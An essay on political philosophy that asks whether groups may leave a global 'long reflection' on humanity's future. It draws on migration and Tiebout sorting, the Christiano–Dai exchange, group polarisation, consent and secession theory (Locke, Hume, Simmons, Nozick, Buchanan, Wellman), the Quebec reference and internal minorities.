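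Tiebout's model makes strong assumptions. People can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. They don't need to live near a job, because the model assumes everyone lives on dividends. Nothing one town does affects its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, and it tries to attract people when it is below that size and to lose them when it is above.

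Tiebout uses a beach to explain a town's ideal size. The residents want a certain amount of beach per family, which comes to 500 yards at the town's ideal population of 13,000. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town cannot double in size, because 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards. Anyone else who wants to live there must take the next best town, and loses little if a similar one exists.

Tiebout knew that real towns differ from this model. Moving costs money, and the more it costs, the less accurately people's choice of town reflects their wishes. Towns also affect one another. A town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease helps the next town, while one with poor policing harms it. He thought some joint authority might be justified where such effects are large enough. By the same reasoning, restraint during a long reflection would also call for a joint authority, though Tiebout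 was not writing about that.

His assumption that preferences are "set" causes more trouble for anyone who wants to learn about value. His model shows how people who already know what they want can get it, but people in a reflection are trying to find out what they ought to want. Sorting them by their present tastes would give them more congenial neighbours but might leave all their mistakes in place.

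### What migrants can tell the rest of humanity

MacAskill relies on this idea in *What We Owe the Future*. He wants societies to become more diverse in their cultures and ideas, with "fairly free migration" between them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes this as letting people leave unattractive societies for more attractive ones. MacAskill says that people's moving is at least some evidence that the new society is better for those who moved. He does not think a higher birth rate or faster economic growth shows that a society is morally superior.

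MacAskill suggests widening the choice with charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them. Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* quotes a passage in which he imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities, and says that people could find out by observation which produces the best society. His example is Shenzhen, where China introduced more liberal economic policies in 1979 and average yearly income grew two-hundredfold over forty years.

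Matt Johnson, in the Quillette review, objects to using inhabited cities as laboratories. He doubts that many people would vote to live in the anarchist one, and he thinks history and comparisons between existing states already provide the evidence. He adds that Shenzhen grew through market reforms that had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This is a fair criticism of the example, since Shenzhen tested a familiar policy in a new place, not a new form of society. His objection to laboratories is weaker if adults choose to move to a city knowing its rules. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, notes that Shenzhen is the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval, and that he leaves out the massacre at Tiananmen Square. The government that allowed the Shenzhen experiment also shot people who wanted a different kind of change,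 and income figures do not reflect that.

Another critic of the long reflection accepts that migration is a credible signal, because people give up a great deal to move, but points out that a society can attract migrants while living off others, for instance by begging or extorting resources. In the critic's main example, one society raises large families, while its neighbour has no children and is very slightly happier. Some of the first society's young people move next door in every generation. A count of migrants would always favour the childless society, although it would die out within a lifetime without new arrivals.

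The critic also finds a conflict within MacAskill's proposals. MacAskill wants to stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and suggests that this might require international rules, similar to antitrust laws, to prevent any country from becoming too populous. But such a limit would shut people out of the places they most wanted to enter. The critic thinks that the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, in which case the United States might have to halt immigration on the first day of the reflection, or even deport people. After that, nobody could move there however much better it was, so migration would no longer show which society people preferred. People who expected the limit would also have a reason to move before it took effect.

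The comparison with antitrust law does not help MacAskill either. As the critic explains, the law allows a company to be a monopoly and forbids only certain unfair methods of becoming or remaining one. An equivalent rule for countries would forbid them to gain people through slavery but let them grow as large as migration made them. That would preserve the evidence but not prevent the domination that worries MacAskill.

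Tiebout's crowded beach suggests a partial answer. A country that was full could publish how many people had applied to enter, and other places could copy its laws. Applying is much easier than moving, though, so a waiting list is weaker evidence than actual arrivals, and a copy may lack the wealth or location that made the original attractive. Societies that live off others are a harder problem, because counting arrivals doesn't show who supports them. Investigators would have to trace where a society's money, food and people came from.

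Even perfect migration figures would mostly show where people are comfortable. Comfort is relevant evidence if morality is about people's welfare, but the figures cover only people who can move. Free settlers went to plantation colonies because they expected to do well there, while the enslaved people who worked the plantations could not leave. The figures also leave out farm animals and people not yet born, whose interests MacAskill thinks we neglect. A society might lose people because it was doing the right thing, such as taxing itself heavily to help poor foreigners. Departures are probably more informative than arrivals, since people who give up a lot to flee are usually escaping something bad, but a society can treat outsiders terribly without giving its own members a reason to flee.

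Mill's experiments in living could provide another kind of evidence. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, recalls a 1991 paper by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that uses Mill's life as the model. Mill grew up on Jeremy Bentham's theory of the good, tried to live by it, and fell into a depression at the age of twenty. Anderson treats this as a valid test that counted against the theory. A community that lived by a moral view could similarly discover that nobody can sustain it, or that it leaves out something people need. To learn from this, the rest of humanity would have to ask members what had happened to them and ask former members why they left. But Mill learned only how the theory affected his own life, and people may be deeply satisfied with a life that wrongs others.

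MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wants the right values to guide the future, not whichever ones happened to win out. A society can win out by attracting the most migrants, so by his standard, its popularity doesn't show that it is morally correct.

### Thinking apart and meeting again

Groups that exchange migrants remain in contact, but in 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, considered whether groups should sometimes think separately. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, campaigning, advertising and war. Competition favours views that help people win, and Christiano would like the results of deliberation not to depend on competition.

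The parties could agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking. That would be very demanding, because they would have to halt fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano prefers to let the competition continue but keep it separate from the thinking. He imagines people delegating it to AI systems that earn money for them and keep them safe. When people have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the systems how to use the influence they have gained.

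People need to talk in order to learn from one another, but each also has a motive to mislead the others or play on their fears. They may even race to become more intelligent so that they can manipulate each other. One possible remedy is for them to deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready. They could still deal with each other in the meantime, but would not really learn from each other.

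Christiano worries that when separate communities met, either might have decided while apart to treat the other as an adversary, which would make it very hard to negotiate in good faith. He suggests that they might share detailed records of their history, or that each might join new communities built for the purpose, whose origins everyone could trust. He calls such approaches exotic and expects the process to be messy.

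Separate groups could also end up unequal in power. Christiano observes that people have a reason to promise each other respect while they do not know which of them will end up stronger, and that they lose this opportunity once they know. Groups that planned to separate would therefore do well to agree on the terms of their reunion before they left. Even then, the weaker group would depend on the stronger one to keep its word.

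Separation would also remove a check on bad reasoning. Communities that are careless or have poor standards of evidence normally lose ground to those with more care and more accurate beliefs. If everyone's resources were safe whatever they believed, a community could reach an absurd conclusion and devote a vast fortune to it. Christiano finds this frightening, although he still favours separation on balance. He would keep some safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

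The writer Wei Dai replied that the danger was much greater, because perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other peoples, or because other peoples adopted the standards to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Beliefs also work partly as signals, as clothes do, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. Some groups happened upon effective standards and expanded at the expense of others, but without competition it is unclear what would correct the drift.

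Dai and Christiano also gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation could lose. Dai thought it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed about 20 per cent, half of it from fairly easy mistakes. He thought competition might prevent half of those, saving 5 per cent of the total value. He saw little evidence that societies' reasoning declines permanently. Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but asked what would make people abandon the bad ideas they had talked themselves into.

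These figures are guesses, and history does not clearly favour either. Conquest spread the conquerors' religions as well as their science, so success in competition is a poor guide to who reasons well about ethics. Still, the disagreement affects what separate communities would be for. If Christiano is right, a few secure communities could each correct their mistakes at their own pace. If Dai is right, there would need to be many communities that occasionally divide, with the better ones growing and the worse ones shrinking. That would bring back much of the rivalry that the reflection should suspend. Migration would be the gentlest way for good communities to grow, but a limit on population would block it.

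### What happens when like-minded people talk alone

Neither Christiano nor Dai cites experiments, but psychologists have studied how opinions change inside groups. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, applies their research to politics. He concentrates on group polarisation, in which people who discuss a question together move towards a more extreme version of what they already tended to think. For example, people who mildly favour gun control will probably favour it strongly after talking to one another.

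He gives two explanations for the shift. People care about their reputation in the group and their self-image, so they adjust their position to what the others seem to approve of. They also mostly hear arguments for one side, because a group that leans one way can think of more reasons for leaning that way. The shift tends to be larger if the members start with extreme views or share a strong identity. If they meet regularly and rarely hear from anyone who disagrees, they are likely to go further.

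Sunstein cites a 1976 jury simulation in which the psychologists David Myers and Martin Kaplan gave people accounts of traffic cases, some of which made the defendant look guilty and others innocent. Each person judged the defendants' guilt and punishment before and after discussing some of the cases in a group. After the discussion, people were harsher on the defendants who had looked guilty and more lenient towards those who had looked innocent, but their judgements of cases they had not discussed did not shift in this way. Several other mock-jury studies were not designed to test for this polarisation, but it appeared wherever their published data allowed a check.

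The 1976 jurors began with leanings that reflected the evidence, so discussion may have improved their verdicts. If a group began with a prejudice, discussion would strengthen that instead. Mock jurors are strangers who meet briefly, and no experiment has followed a community through centuries of discussion. But leavers would have the characteristics that strengthen polarisation, since they would share an identity, meet constantly and have left partly to get away from people who disagreed with them. The people they left behind would become more like-minded too.

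Separate communities would therefore probably come to differ a great deal, but that variety would not necessarily show that they had reached their conclusions by independent inquiry. If ten groups leave over ten disagreements and each becomes more extreme, their conclusions may mostly be exaggerations of the views they started with.

Separate discussion can also correct the tendency of mixed groups to give the least weight to people of low status. Sunstein thinks such people may need to talk among themselves before they can work out their views and get others to hear them. A small nation in a debate among ten billion people could be in that position. Sunstein also mentions the political scientist James Fishkin, who brings together people with varied opinions and gives them material presenting competing claims. Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. So the best arrangement may be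 for a group to spend some time apart and then enter a mixed discussion of this kind, which a group that leaves for good cannot do.

### One inquiry or ten

A simple calculation shows how much the case for separation depends on such details. Suppose a single common inquiry has a 30 per cent chance of discovering how humanity should use the future, and its answer then applies everywhere. Alternatively, suppose ten communities inquire independently, each with a 30 per cent chance of success and control over a tenth of the future.

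On average, 30 per cent of the future goes well whether one inquiry decides all of it or ten communities independently decide a tenth each, if each has a 30 per cent chance of getting it right. But the single inquiry has a 70 per cent chance of getting everything wrong, while the chance that all ten communities fail is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. There is therefore about a 97 per cent chance that at least one community succeeds, though the chance that all ten do is only about six in a million.

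If each community keeps its own tenth, splitting works like insurance. It would appeal to people who think most of what matters would be achieved if a small part of the future went well, but people who think twice as much of a good thing is always twice as valuable would have no reason to prefer it. Trade between the communities could make the split more attractive, as in MacAskill's division of the universe into ten billion shares.

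The 97 per cent matters far more if a community that finds the truth can convince the others, because one success could then be enough for the whole future. But the others have to be able to recognise that success. If the most persuasive community is no more likely to be right than any other, it has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and once it has converted everyone, humanity is no better off than with a single inquiry. Polarised communities that met again as adversaries would be poor judges of who had succeeded.

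Other changes to the example also matter. In each row below, the single inquiry still has a 30 per cent chance of success.

| Assumption about the ten communities | Average share of the future that goes well | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 30% chance | 30% | 97% |
| A 50% chance that one shared error defeats them all | 30% | 50% |
| Small inquiries do worse, with a 10% chance each | 10% | 65% |
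| Each failure has a 1 in 20 chance of ruining everyone's future | 22% | 68% |

In the second row, the communities might all make the same mistake, because they would all consist of human beings with much of their history in common. If they avoid it, each has a 60 per cent chance of success, which keeps its overall chance at 30 per cent. Adding more communities would not help if they all make this mistake, because none of them could then succeed.

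A common inquiry might also do better because it can pool experts, evidence and money. If each small inquiry has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the average share that goes well falls to a third of what the single inquiry achieves, but the chance of at least one success is still 65 per cent, more than twice the single inquiry's chance. Whether that makes up for the loss again depends on whether the others would recognise the right answer and adopt it.

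The last row concerns failures that are worse than nothing. If a failed community harms only its own tenth of the future, the average harm is the same for one inquiry as for ten. But if a failure can spread, ten communities are riskier. The single inquiry fails 70 per cent of the time and then has a 1 in 20 chance of ruining everything, so the risk is 3.5 per cent. Ten communities that each carry that risk have a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one such disaster.

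These numbers are invented, but they suggest that communities should think and live apart while remaining under restraint, so that their mistakes do not become everyone's. They would need to be able to refuse or opt out of the common debate, but not to secede or leave the Earth. The authority could instead set up ten separate inquiries itself and keep them in touch with one another. That would take fewer resources, but the authority would choose the inquiries and would be likely to leave out any it considered absurd. Mill observed that the majority, being satisfied with its own ways, cannot understand why they should not be good enough for everybody. People who had grown up in Hanson's static world would find it especially hard to understand why anyone should live differently, so a group that wanted to try something else would need to be able to start without their approval.

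## Consent, secession and whether there is a right to leave

A group might have nothing to teach anybody else, and its departure might put no pressure on the authority, but it could still ask what entitles the authority to keep it in. Schliesser complained that MacAskill and his allies legislate for humanity without its consent. Consent theorists, who hold that governments get their authority from the agreement of the people they govern, can turn that complaint into an argument:

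1. An authority has a right to rule people only if they have consented to it.
2. Hardly anyone will have consented expressly to the authority over the reflection, for instance by signing something.
3. Living under an authority counts as consent only if leaving is a real option.
4. Nobody can leave an arrangement that covers all of humanity.
5. The authority over the reflection therefore has no right to rule most people, unless somebody creates a way out.

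The philosophers who developed these premises were writing about ordinary states. The claim about express consent becomes stronger the longer the reflection lasts. Even if everybody alive at the start signed a treaty, a reflection of 10,000 years would span some 400 generations, and only the first would have signed.

### Emigrants and sleeping passengers

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can place them under a government. A father cannot consent for his son. Since few people formally agree to obey, Locke added tacit consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads consents to its laws for as long as he does so.

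Tacit consent ends when a person gives up his land and leaves. He may then join another commonwealth, or found one with others in any part of the world that is "free and unpossessed". Someone who has expressly agreed to join must remain a subject for good, unless the government dissolves or expels him. In a long reflection, this rule would oddly allow the founders' grandchildren to leave because they had merely grown up under the treaty, but not the founders who signed it.

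Locke thought people had a right to emigrate but not to secede. The land stays with the commonwealth, so emigrants need somewhere else to go, and Locke thought small states had multiplied in this way only while there was "room enough". If the reflection covers every habitable place on Earth, the only unpossessed places left are in space, where MacAskill wants humanity to hold back.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that even in an ordinary state, most people have no real choice about whether to leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages is not free to leave his country, so Hume thought that staying did not show consent. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining on board.

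Hume argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no free choice to leave his country. Money and language lessons would help him, because there are other countries he could move to. Under a global reflection, even a rich person who spoke ten languages would have nowhere to go.

Hume's own conclusion is much less helpful to leavers. He granted that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but he thought almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. He therefore traced their authority to the needs of society, which could not survive unless people obeyed magistrates. He thought promises bind for the same reason, so deriving the duty to obey from a promise adds nothing. A defender of the reflection could similarly argue that humanity will not survive its own technology without common rules, and that everyone must therefore follow them, whether or not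 they agreed to them.

That reply rejects the first premise of the consent argument, but it justifies only what survival requires. It could support inspecting laboratories that work on dangerous viruses, though it would not show that anyone has to join a debate about the good life or live by the outcome.

Hume also explained why a society cannot ask each generation for its consent. If one generation left all at once and the next replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers could choose their own constitution. But people are born and die every hour, so the young have to conform, more or less, to the constitution they find. He accepted gradual improvements but feared violent ones. Over 400 generations, this advice would favour whatever the founders set up, including their mistakes.

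### When staying counts as consent

A. John Simmons did much to persuade other philosophers that residence is not consent. His *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) begins with a case where silence does amount to consent. A company chairman moves next week's board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, because they knew that he was asking them, had time to object and knew when that time was up. Simmons adds that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have terrible consequences. If the chairman had told members to object by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence would not have been consent.

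Living in a modern state fails this test because no government asks its residents whether they consent. An authority over the reflection could ask, perhaps by sending everyone the terms at age 25 and giving them a year to object. Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons discusses, describes a similar offer. In it, any Athenian who reached manhood and disliked the city's laws could take his property and go wherever he wished, but if he stayed, he had agreed to obey them.

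Simmons doubts that even a formal offer would make staying count as consent. A government could pay poor emigrants' fares, but it could not send their home, family and friends with them, and most people value these above everything else. Klosko's *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (1991) considers reforms meant to give governments real consent and finds them inadequate. It rejects the most obvious one, "consent-or-leave", as coercive.

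Secession largely avoids the difficulty Simmons raises, because a group that secedes keeps its homes and neighbours and changes only the authority over them. An authority that wanted to count residence as consent would therefore do better to let whole territories withdraw than to pay for individuals to emigrate. But anyone in a departing territory who wanted to remain in the reflection would have to move or accept leaving it.

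Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019) defends the older view. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see. The man is glad to be there, so he stays voluntarily even though he could not leave. Puryear argues that most residents of liberal democracies also want to live where they do, so they stay voluntarily however hard it would be to leave. He adds that they can consent without intending to. If a host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to pay towards the cleaning, a guest who loses track of time still owes the money.

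On Puryear's view, people can consent by staying even if they have no way out, so the third premise of the consent argument is false. But almost everybody wants to live on Earth, and would want to no matter who governed it. Puryear limits his claim to a state's lawful actions and excludes people whose wishes result from brainwashing or something like it. Even with these limits, his view implies that nearly everyone would consent to any reasonably lawful world authority simply by being content to live on Earth.

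Puryear also concedes that people who want to leave but cannot have not consented by staying. He guesses that they make up less than a tenth of the US population. In the reflection, they would be the people asking for a way out, so they would not have consented to the authority even under the theory most favourable to it.

The authority might instead appeal to fairness. Simmons thinks that Locke confused consent with a different source of obligation. Someone who enjoys police protection may owe something in return, out of fairness or gratitude, without having agreed to it. Leavers would still benefit from the world's defences against asteroids and engineered plagues, since the authority could hardly protect the rest of the planet and leave them out. This is a fair reason to ask them for money but a poor reason to require their presence at the debate, and they could dispute even the payment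 because they could not decline the benefit.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick used the freedom to leave as a test of a whole society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine any world they would like to live in. The inhabitants of that world may imagine other worlds and move to them. He calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some of its people may not.

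An association is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join. Its founder could not rule it as an absolute monarch, because the subjects would all do better by leaving together and setting up the same society without him. In general, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association of their own, since that group would secede.

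By this definition, a reflection that nobody may leave is an east-berlin, however good its debates are. But Nozick's imagined worlds are separate, so emigrants cannot harm the people they leave behind except by ceasing to contribute. In the real universe, emigrants could harm them in other ways. Suppose that ten groups each get 5 units of benefit from the reflection, but one could get 8 by leaving to claim distant resources, which would reduce each of the others to 3. Nozick's test includes the leaver's gain of 3 units but not the others' total loss of 18.

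Nozick's proposal for the actual world is a framework in which many communities live under a minimal state that protects people's rights and does little else. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that the communities need not be libertarian, even though the framework is. One might have private property, another might be a kibbutz, and a community could make a particular form of worship central to its public life. A period of reflection built on these lines would have a few rules for everyone and leave the inquiry to the communities that wanted it.

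Nozick thought such a framework could be just without everyone's consent, as long as it took away nobody's rights. Simmons (2005), in *Consent Theory for Libertarians*, argues that libertarians should require actual consent instead. Nozick later narrowed what a society may demand by force to an "ethics of respect", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes as a set of negative rights, meaning rights not to have certain things done to you. For Nozick, then, the framework could enforce a restraint only if breaching it would violate somebody's rights.

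Chandran Kukathas's model has no central state. *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that the liberal society is the sea and the associations are islands, and that people may move between them or create new ones. According to *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021), each community governs its members by its own beliefs, even illiberal ones, but it may not enslave people or physically prevent them from leaving, and it must tolerate the other communities.

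In the archipelago, a reflection could only be one association among many. Its supporters could debate for 10,000 years, but they would have no claim on anyone else's time. Mutual toleration might still forbid one association from doing something that would devastate the others. But the archipelago has no central body to decide which actions would do that or to prevent them, and the reflection needs somebody to do both.

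Kukathas also sets a very low standard for being free to leave. He considers Fatima, a wife and mother who has accepted her life in her village, free because nobody would stop her from going, even if she does not know that she could. By that standard, the contented people of Hanson's static world would be free although they had never heard of anyone leaving it. Baccarini and Perhat reply with an invented woman who hates her life and stays only because she has never learned of an alternative. Nobody is stopping her either, but her conscience has no protection. They argue that a real freedom to leave also requires information, skills and the prospect of a decent life elsewhere. Susan Okin makes a similar criticism of exit rights on behalf of women. A small nation would need the same things to be free to leave in this fuller sense.

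### Secession without a grievance

In Locke's account, emigrants leave their land behind, and in Kukathas's, dissenters move to another island. Theories of secession cover when a group may leave and take territory with it. They differ mainly on whether the group must first have suffered an injustice.

An example will help to compare them. A prosperous country of five million people is taking part in the reflection, and the authority has treated it fairly and listened to it. Four-fifths of its voters now want to leave because they believe their religion settled the main questions of value long ago.

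The American philosopher Allen Buchanan would not give this country a unilateral right to leave. In *Theories of Secession* (1997), he defended the "remedial right only" view, on which secession is a last resort against serious injustice, much as many people think of revolution. A group gains this right if the state violates its members' basic human rights or holds territory that it took unjustly from them. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he added a third ground, the state's persistent breach of agreements on self-government. Disagreement is not one of these grounds, so the country would have to negotiate its departure or stay.

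Buchanan was choosing a rule for international law, and he worried about the incentives it would create. If any region could secede with majority support, governments would have a reason to deny regions the self-government that makes independence feasible. An authority over the reflection might likewise try to keep groups dependent on it. But a purely remedial right, which arises only after an injustice, would come too late to help with the worst injustice the authority could commit, which is locking in the wrong future.

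Primary-right theorists hold that a group may secede without having suffered any injustice. Harry Beran argued in *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984) that a liberal state should be a voluntary union, so a group concentrated in one area may leave if most of its members want to. That group must in turn allow groups within its own territory to do the same. Beran had earlier argued that adults accept membership of a state by remaining in it, which is easier to believe if people can withdraw together without giving up their homes.

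The country of five million would probably pass Beran's test, though he allowed exceptions, including for a group too small to run a state and for territory that is culturally, economically or militarily essential to those who remain. The authority could easily abuse the military exception, because if one determined group might decide the future for everybody, officials could describe almost any territory with a launch site as essential.

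In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), Christopher Heath Wellman argues that a state may coerce people who never consented, because it protects everyone from the dangers of living without a state and does so without placing an unreasonable burden on anyone. He holds that a group able to do the same for its own members has a right to secede, as long as the state it leaves can still do so for those who remain. The group does not need a grievance and may leave simply because its members want to run their own affairs.

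If one of the jobs of the authority over the reflection is existential security, the country of five million could leave provided that it controlled its own laboratories and rockets as reliably as the authority had, and that everybody else remained as safe as before. A state that left in order to launch its probes would fail the second condition, because its departure would endanger the others.

Wellman's right to leave could also be lost once enough other groups have left. On Jebari and Adler's figures, the total risk during a 10,000-year reflection can be at most about one in a million per year. If each independent group that left added a risk of one in ten million per year, ten departures would reach that limit even if those who stayed added no risk. An eleventh group would then have to stay, even if it was no more dangerous than the first ten and had the same reasons for leaving.

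### The Quebec reference

Canada's Supreme Court has ruled on a case much like that of the contented country. In a 1995 referendum, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4 per cent. The federal government then asked the court whether the province could secede unilaterally. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court held that neither the Canadian constitution nor international law gave it that right.

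The Supreme Court of Canada held that international law entitles a people to independence if it lives under colonial rule or foreign subjugation, and perhaps if its state denies it any meaningful self-government. Quebec met none of these conditions, since it had its own elected government and Quebecers had held the highest offices in Canada. This part of the ruling resembles Buchanan's theory.

But the judges held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate in good faith. Quebec could not dictate the terms, and the talks would have to respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and minority rights. The court left it to politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority, and it did not promise that the talks would succeed.

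A similar rule would suit the country of five million quite well. Its vote would oblige the authority to discuss an exemption from the debate, a smaller contribution to the budget and perhaps different inspectors. The authority could refuse to discuss permission to launch probes. The judges expected that other states, in deciding whether to recognise an independent Quebec, would consider which side had negotiated honestly. But when the arrangement covers all of humanity, no other states exist to make that judgement, and the authority could stall indefinitely with few consequences.

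### Leaving does not license harm

Even full independence would not have freed Quebec from its duties to its neighbours. Canada was fully independent of the United States, but it was still held responsible when fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another.

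Theories of secession concern who governs a people and contain little about what that people may then do to its neighbours. Most rest on the assumption that a new state will keep the rules that bind all states. If restraint is a duty not to harm others, a group cannot escape that duty by seceding, however large the majority and however good its reasons.

Consent theory, which leavers rely on, also supports this objection. A group that fixed the long-term future would impose on everyone else, including people not yet born, an arrangement they had never agreed to and could not leave. The leavers made the same complaint about the authority. Even Locke attached a condition to the freedom to found a new community. He wrote that any number of people may do it because it "injures not the freedom of the rest".

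However, the harm is speculative. The tribunal in the smelter case required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and nobody can produce that for a probe that will reach another galaxy in several million years. The law does forbid some acts that are merely risky, such as drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home safely. But accident records show how much alcohol raises the risk, and no such records exist for estimating how often a given type of act would cause lock-in. The charge of harm is also circular, because to show that a galaxy full of the leavers' descendants would be bad, the authority would have to answer the question that the reflection exists to study.

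A defender can avoid the circularity by arguing that the wrong lies in excluding people from the decision. Somebody who burns the ballots in an election wrongs the voters even if the best candidate takes office. Similarly, a group that settled the future alone would wrong everyone who should have had a say, however good that future turned out to be. This version of the argument is better, but it still depends on showing that the act would settle the future.

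When the evidence is this uncertain, the authority might at least owe compensation to those it stops. According to EBSCO's summary of Nozick's book, people who forbid others to do things that might prove harmless would have to compensate them. A state that grounds its rockets because of a possible danger could reasonably claim compensation from everybody who feels safer as a result. But this would give other states a reason to build rockets.

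The other worry is that a duty of restraint would cover too many acts. A duty to avoid anything that might shape the distant future would have forbidden the founding of Buddhism and Islam, which still influence billions of people. It might also forbid large families, genetic enhancement and new constitutions. If an authority could classify all of these as harm, the duty not to injure others would become a duty to obey that authority.

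Restraint is therefore most plausible as a duty not to harm when it covers only a few kinds of act. These should be acts that later generations could not undo and that would affect people who had not accepted the effects, in ways investigators could trace. Self-copying probes easily qualify, because their builders intend them to spread. A new religion does not, because later generations can give it up. Parents who irreversibly redesign their children's minds are a harder case because, although the children have not agreed to it, no child agrees to an ordinary upbringing either.

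### What a group could leave

If restraint is this narrow, none of these theories gives a group the right to leave it. They differ on the inquiry, enforcement and the result, as the comparison below shows. Its entries apply the theories to a long reflection, which they were not written to address.

| Theory | Taking part in the inquiry | Enforcement | Accepting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent (Simmons) | May leave unless it agreed to take part | May refuse inspection, but others may stop a harmful act | May leave unless it agreed to accept |
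| Framework for utopia (Nozick) | May leave | Bound where others' rights are at stake, perhaps with compensation | May leave |
| Archipelago (Kukathas) | May leave | May refuse any central inspector | May leave |
| Remedial right only (Buchanan) | Freedom of conscience may excuse it without secession | Bound unless the authority commits a serious injustice | Must negotiate unless the authority commits a serious injustice |
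| Voluntary union (Beran) | May leave by majority vote | May leave, unless its territory is essential to the others | May leave by majority vote |
| Functional view (Wellman) | May leave | May substitute its own controls if they work as well | May leave if everyone stays as safe |

The theories disagree most about enforcement, partly because it includes both stopping dangerous acts and inspecting for them. Locke thought that even where there is no government, anyone may punish an offence against natural law. If he was right, outsiders could stop a group that was about to launch its probes, whether or not it had ever accepted their authority. Searching the laboratories of a group that has done nothing wrong is harder to justify. The best argument for doing so is that a group with the power to ruin everyone's future owes the others some assurance that it will not, and owes more as its power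 grows. A fishing village would owe almost none, while a state with rockets would owe a great deal, though it could reasonably ask for inspectors from a body other than the authority it had left.

The result is most troublesome for groups that agreed in advance to accept it. Locke would hold them to the majority's decision, since a member who obeys only the decisions he likes has promised nothing. Simmons thinks the content of the promise matters. A promise to give a friend half of one's income is binding, but a promise to help him commit murder is not. On that view, a group would have to accept a burdensome or disappointing result, but would not have to carry out one that required a grave wrong.

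The duty not to harm also binds the people who stay. If leavers may not decide the future for everyone else, then those who finish the reflection may not use its conclusions to decide the future for the leavers. For example, a decision to rebuild the solar system would need the agreement of every group that had left the reflection but still lived in the solar system.

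## People who cannot leave the group that leaves

In the imagined country of five million, four-fifths of the voters want to leave the reflection. If they use their right to leave, the other fifth will leave too, along with every child in the country. Some of the unwilling may have the money to move abroad, but the rest will lose the protection of the authority's courts.

Political theorists call such people an internal minority, meaning members whose interests the group's leaders may override. They may be dissenters, women or children. Women and children together make up most of an ordinary population, so an internal minority can outnumber the people who override its interests.

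### Why those who most need to leave often cannot

Many liberals hold that a group may run its own affairs as long as its members are free to leave. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin rejected this in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, and that in many religious and ethnic groups these people are girls and women.

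Parents who expect a daughter to become a wife and mother may take her out of school before her brothers, so she has fewer skills to offer an employer outside the group. They may also teach her to defer to men and marry her off young. By the time she can judge her situation, she may have children, and under the group's rules on divorce and custody she could lose them if she leaves. Her brothers have the same legal right to leave, but they have more schooling and would give up less by going.

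This also affects women who stay. Okin had earlier applied Hirschman's theory to marriage, where the spouse who could more easily leave tends to have more say. In the same way, a community's elders have reason to listen to young men who could take their trades elsewhere, and less reason to listen to their sisters. So the rules that make it hard for women to leave are unlikely to change.

Many women would not want to leave even if they could, because they love their families and share the faith, and object only to how the group treats them. Okin thought it unfair to make them choose between equality and everything else they value. Zucker (2022), who studied polygamy and forced marriage in minority communities, likewise argues that many women cannot leave and others do not want to. So a woman's decision to stay is weak evidence that she accepts her treatment.

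A small group asks for rights against the majority because the majority could otherwise override things that matter deeply to it. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argues that the group's own dissenters are just as exposed to its leaders, so they need rights for the same reason. He did not think the option of leaving was enough, because leaving a religion or culture is so painful. His argument would be awkward for five million leavers who say that ten billion people have no right to outvote them on how to live, because a dissenting village of 500 could say the same to the five million.

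### What leaving may cost

The political theorist Brian Barry thought that groups could impose some kinds of costs on people who leave, but not other kinds. In an essay in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003), he defends a church's freedom to treat men and women unequally and to expel anyone who disobeys. But he says the church may neither call on the state to punish them nor let its members attack them, and people who leave must not suffer "gratuitous losses".

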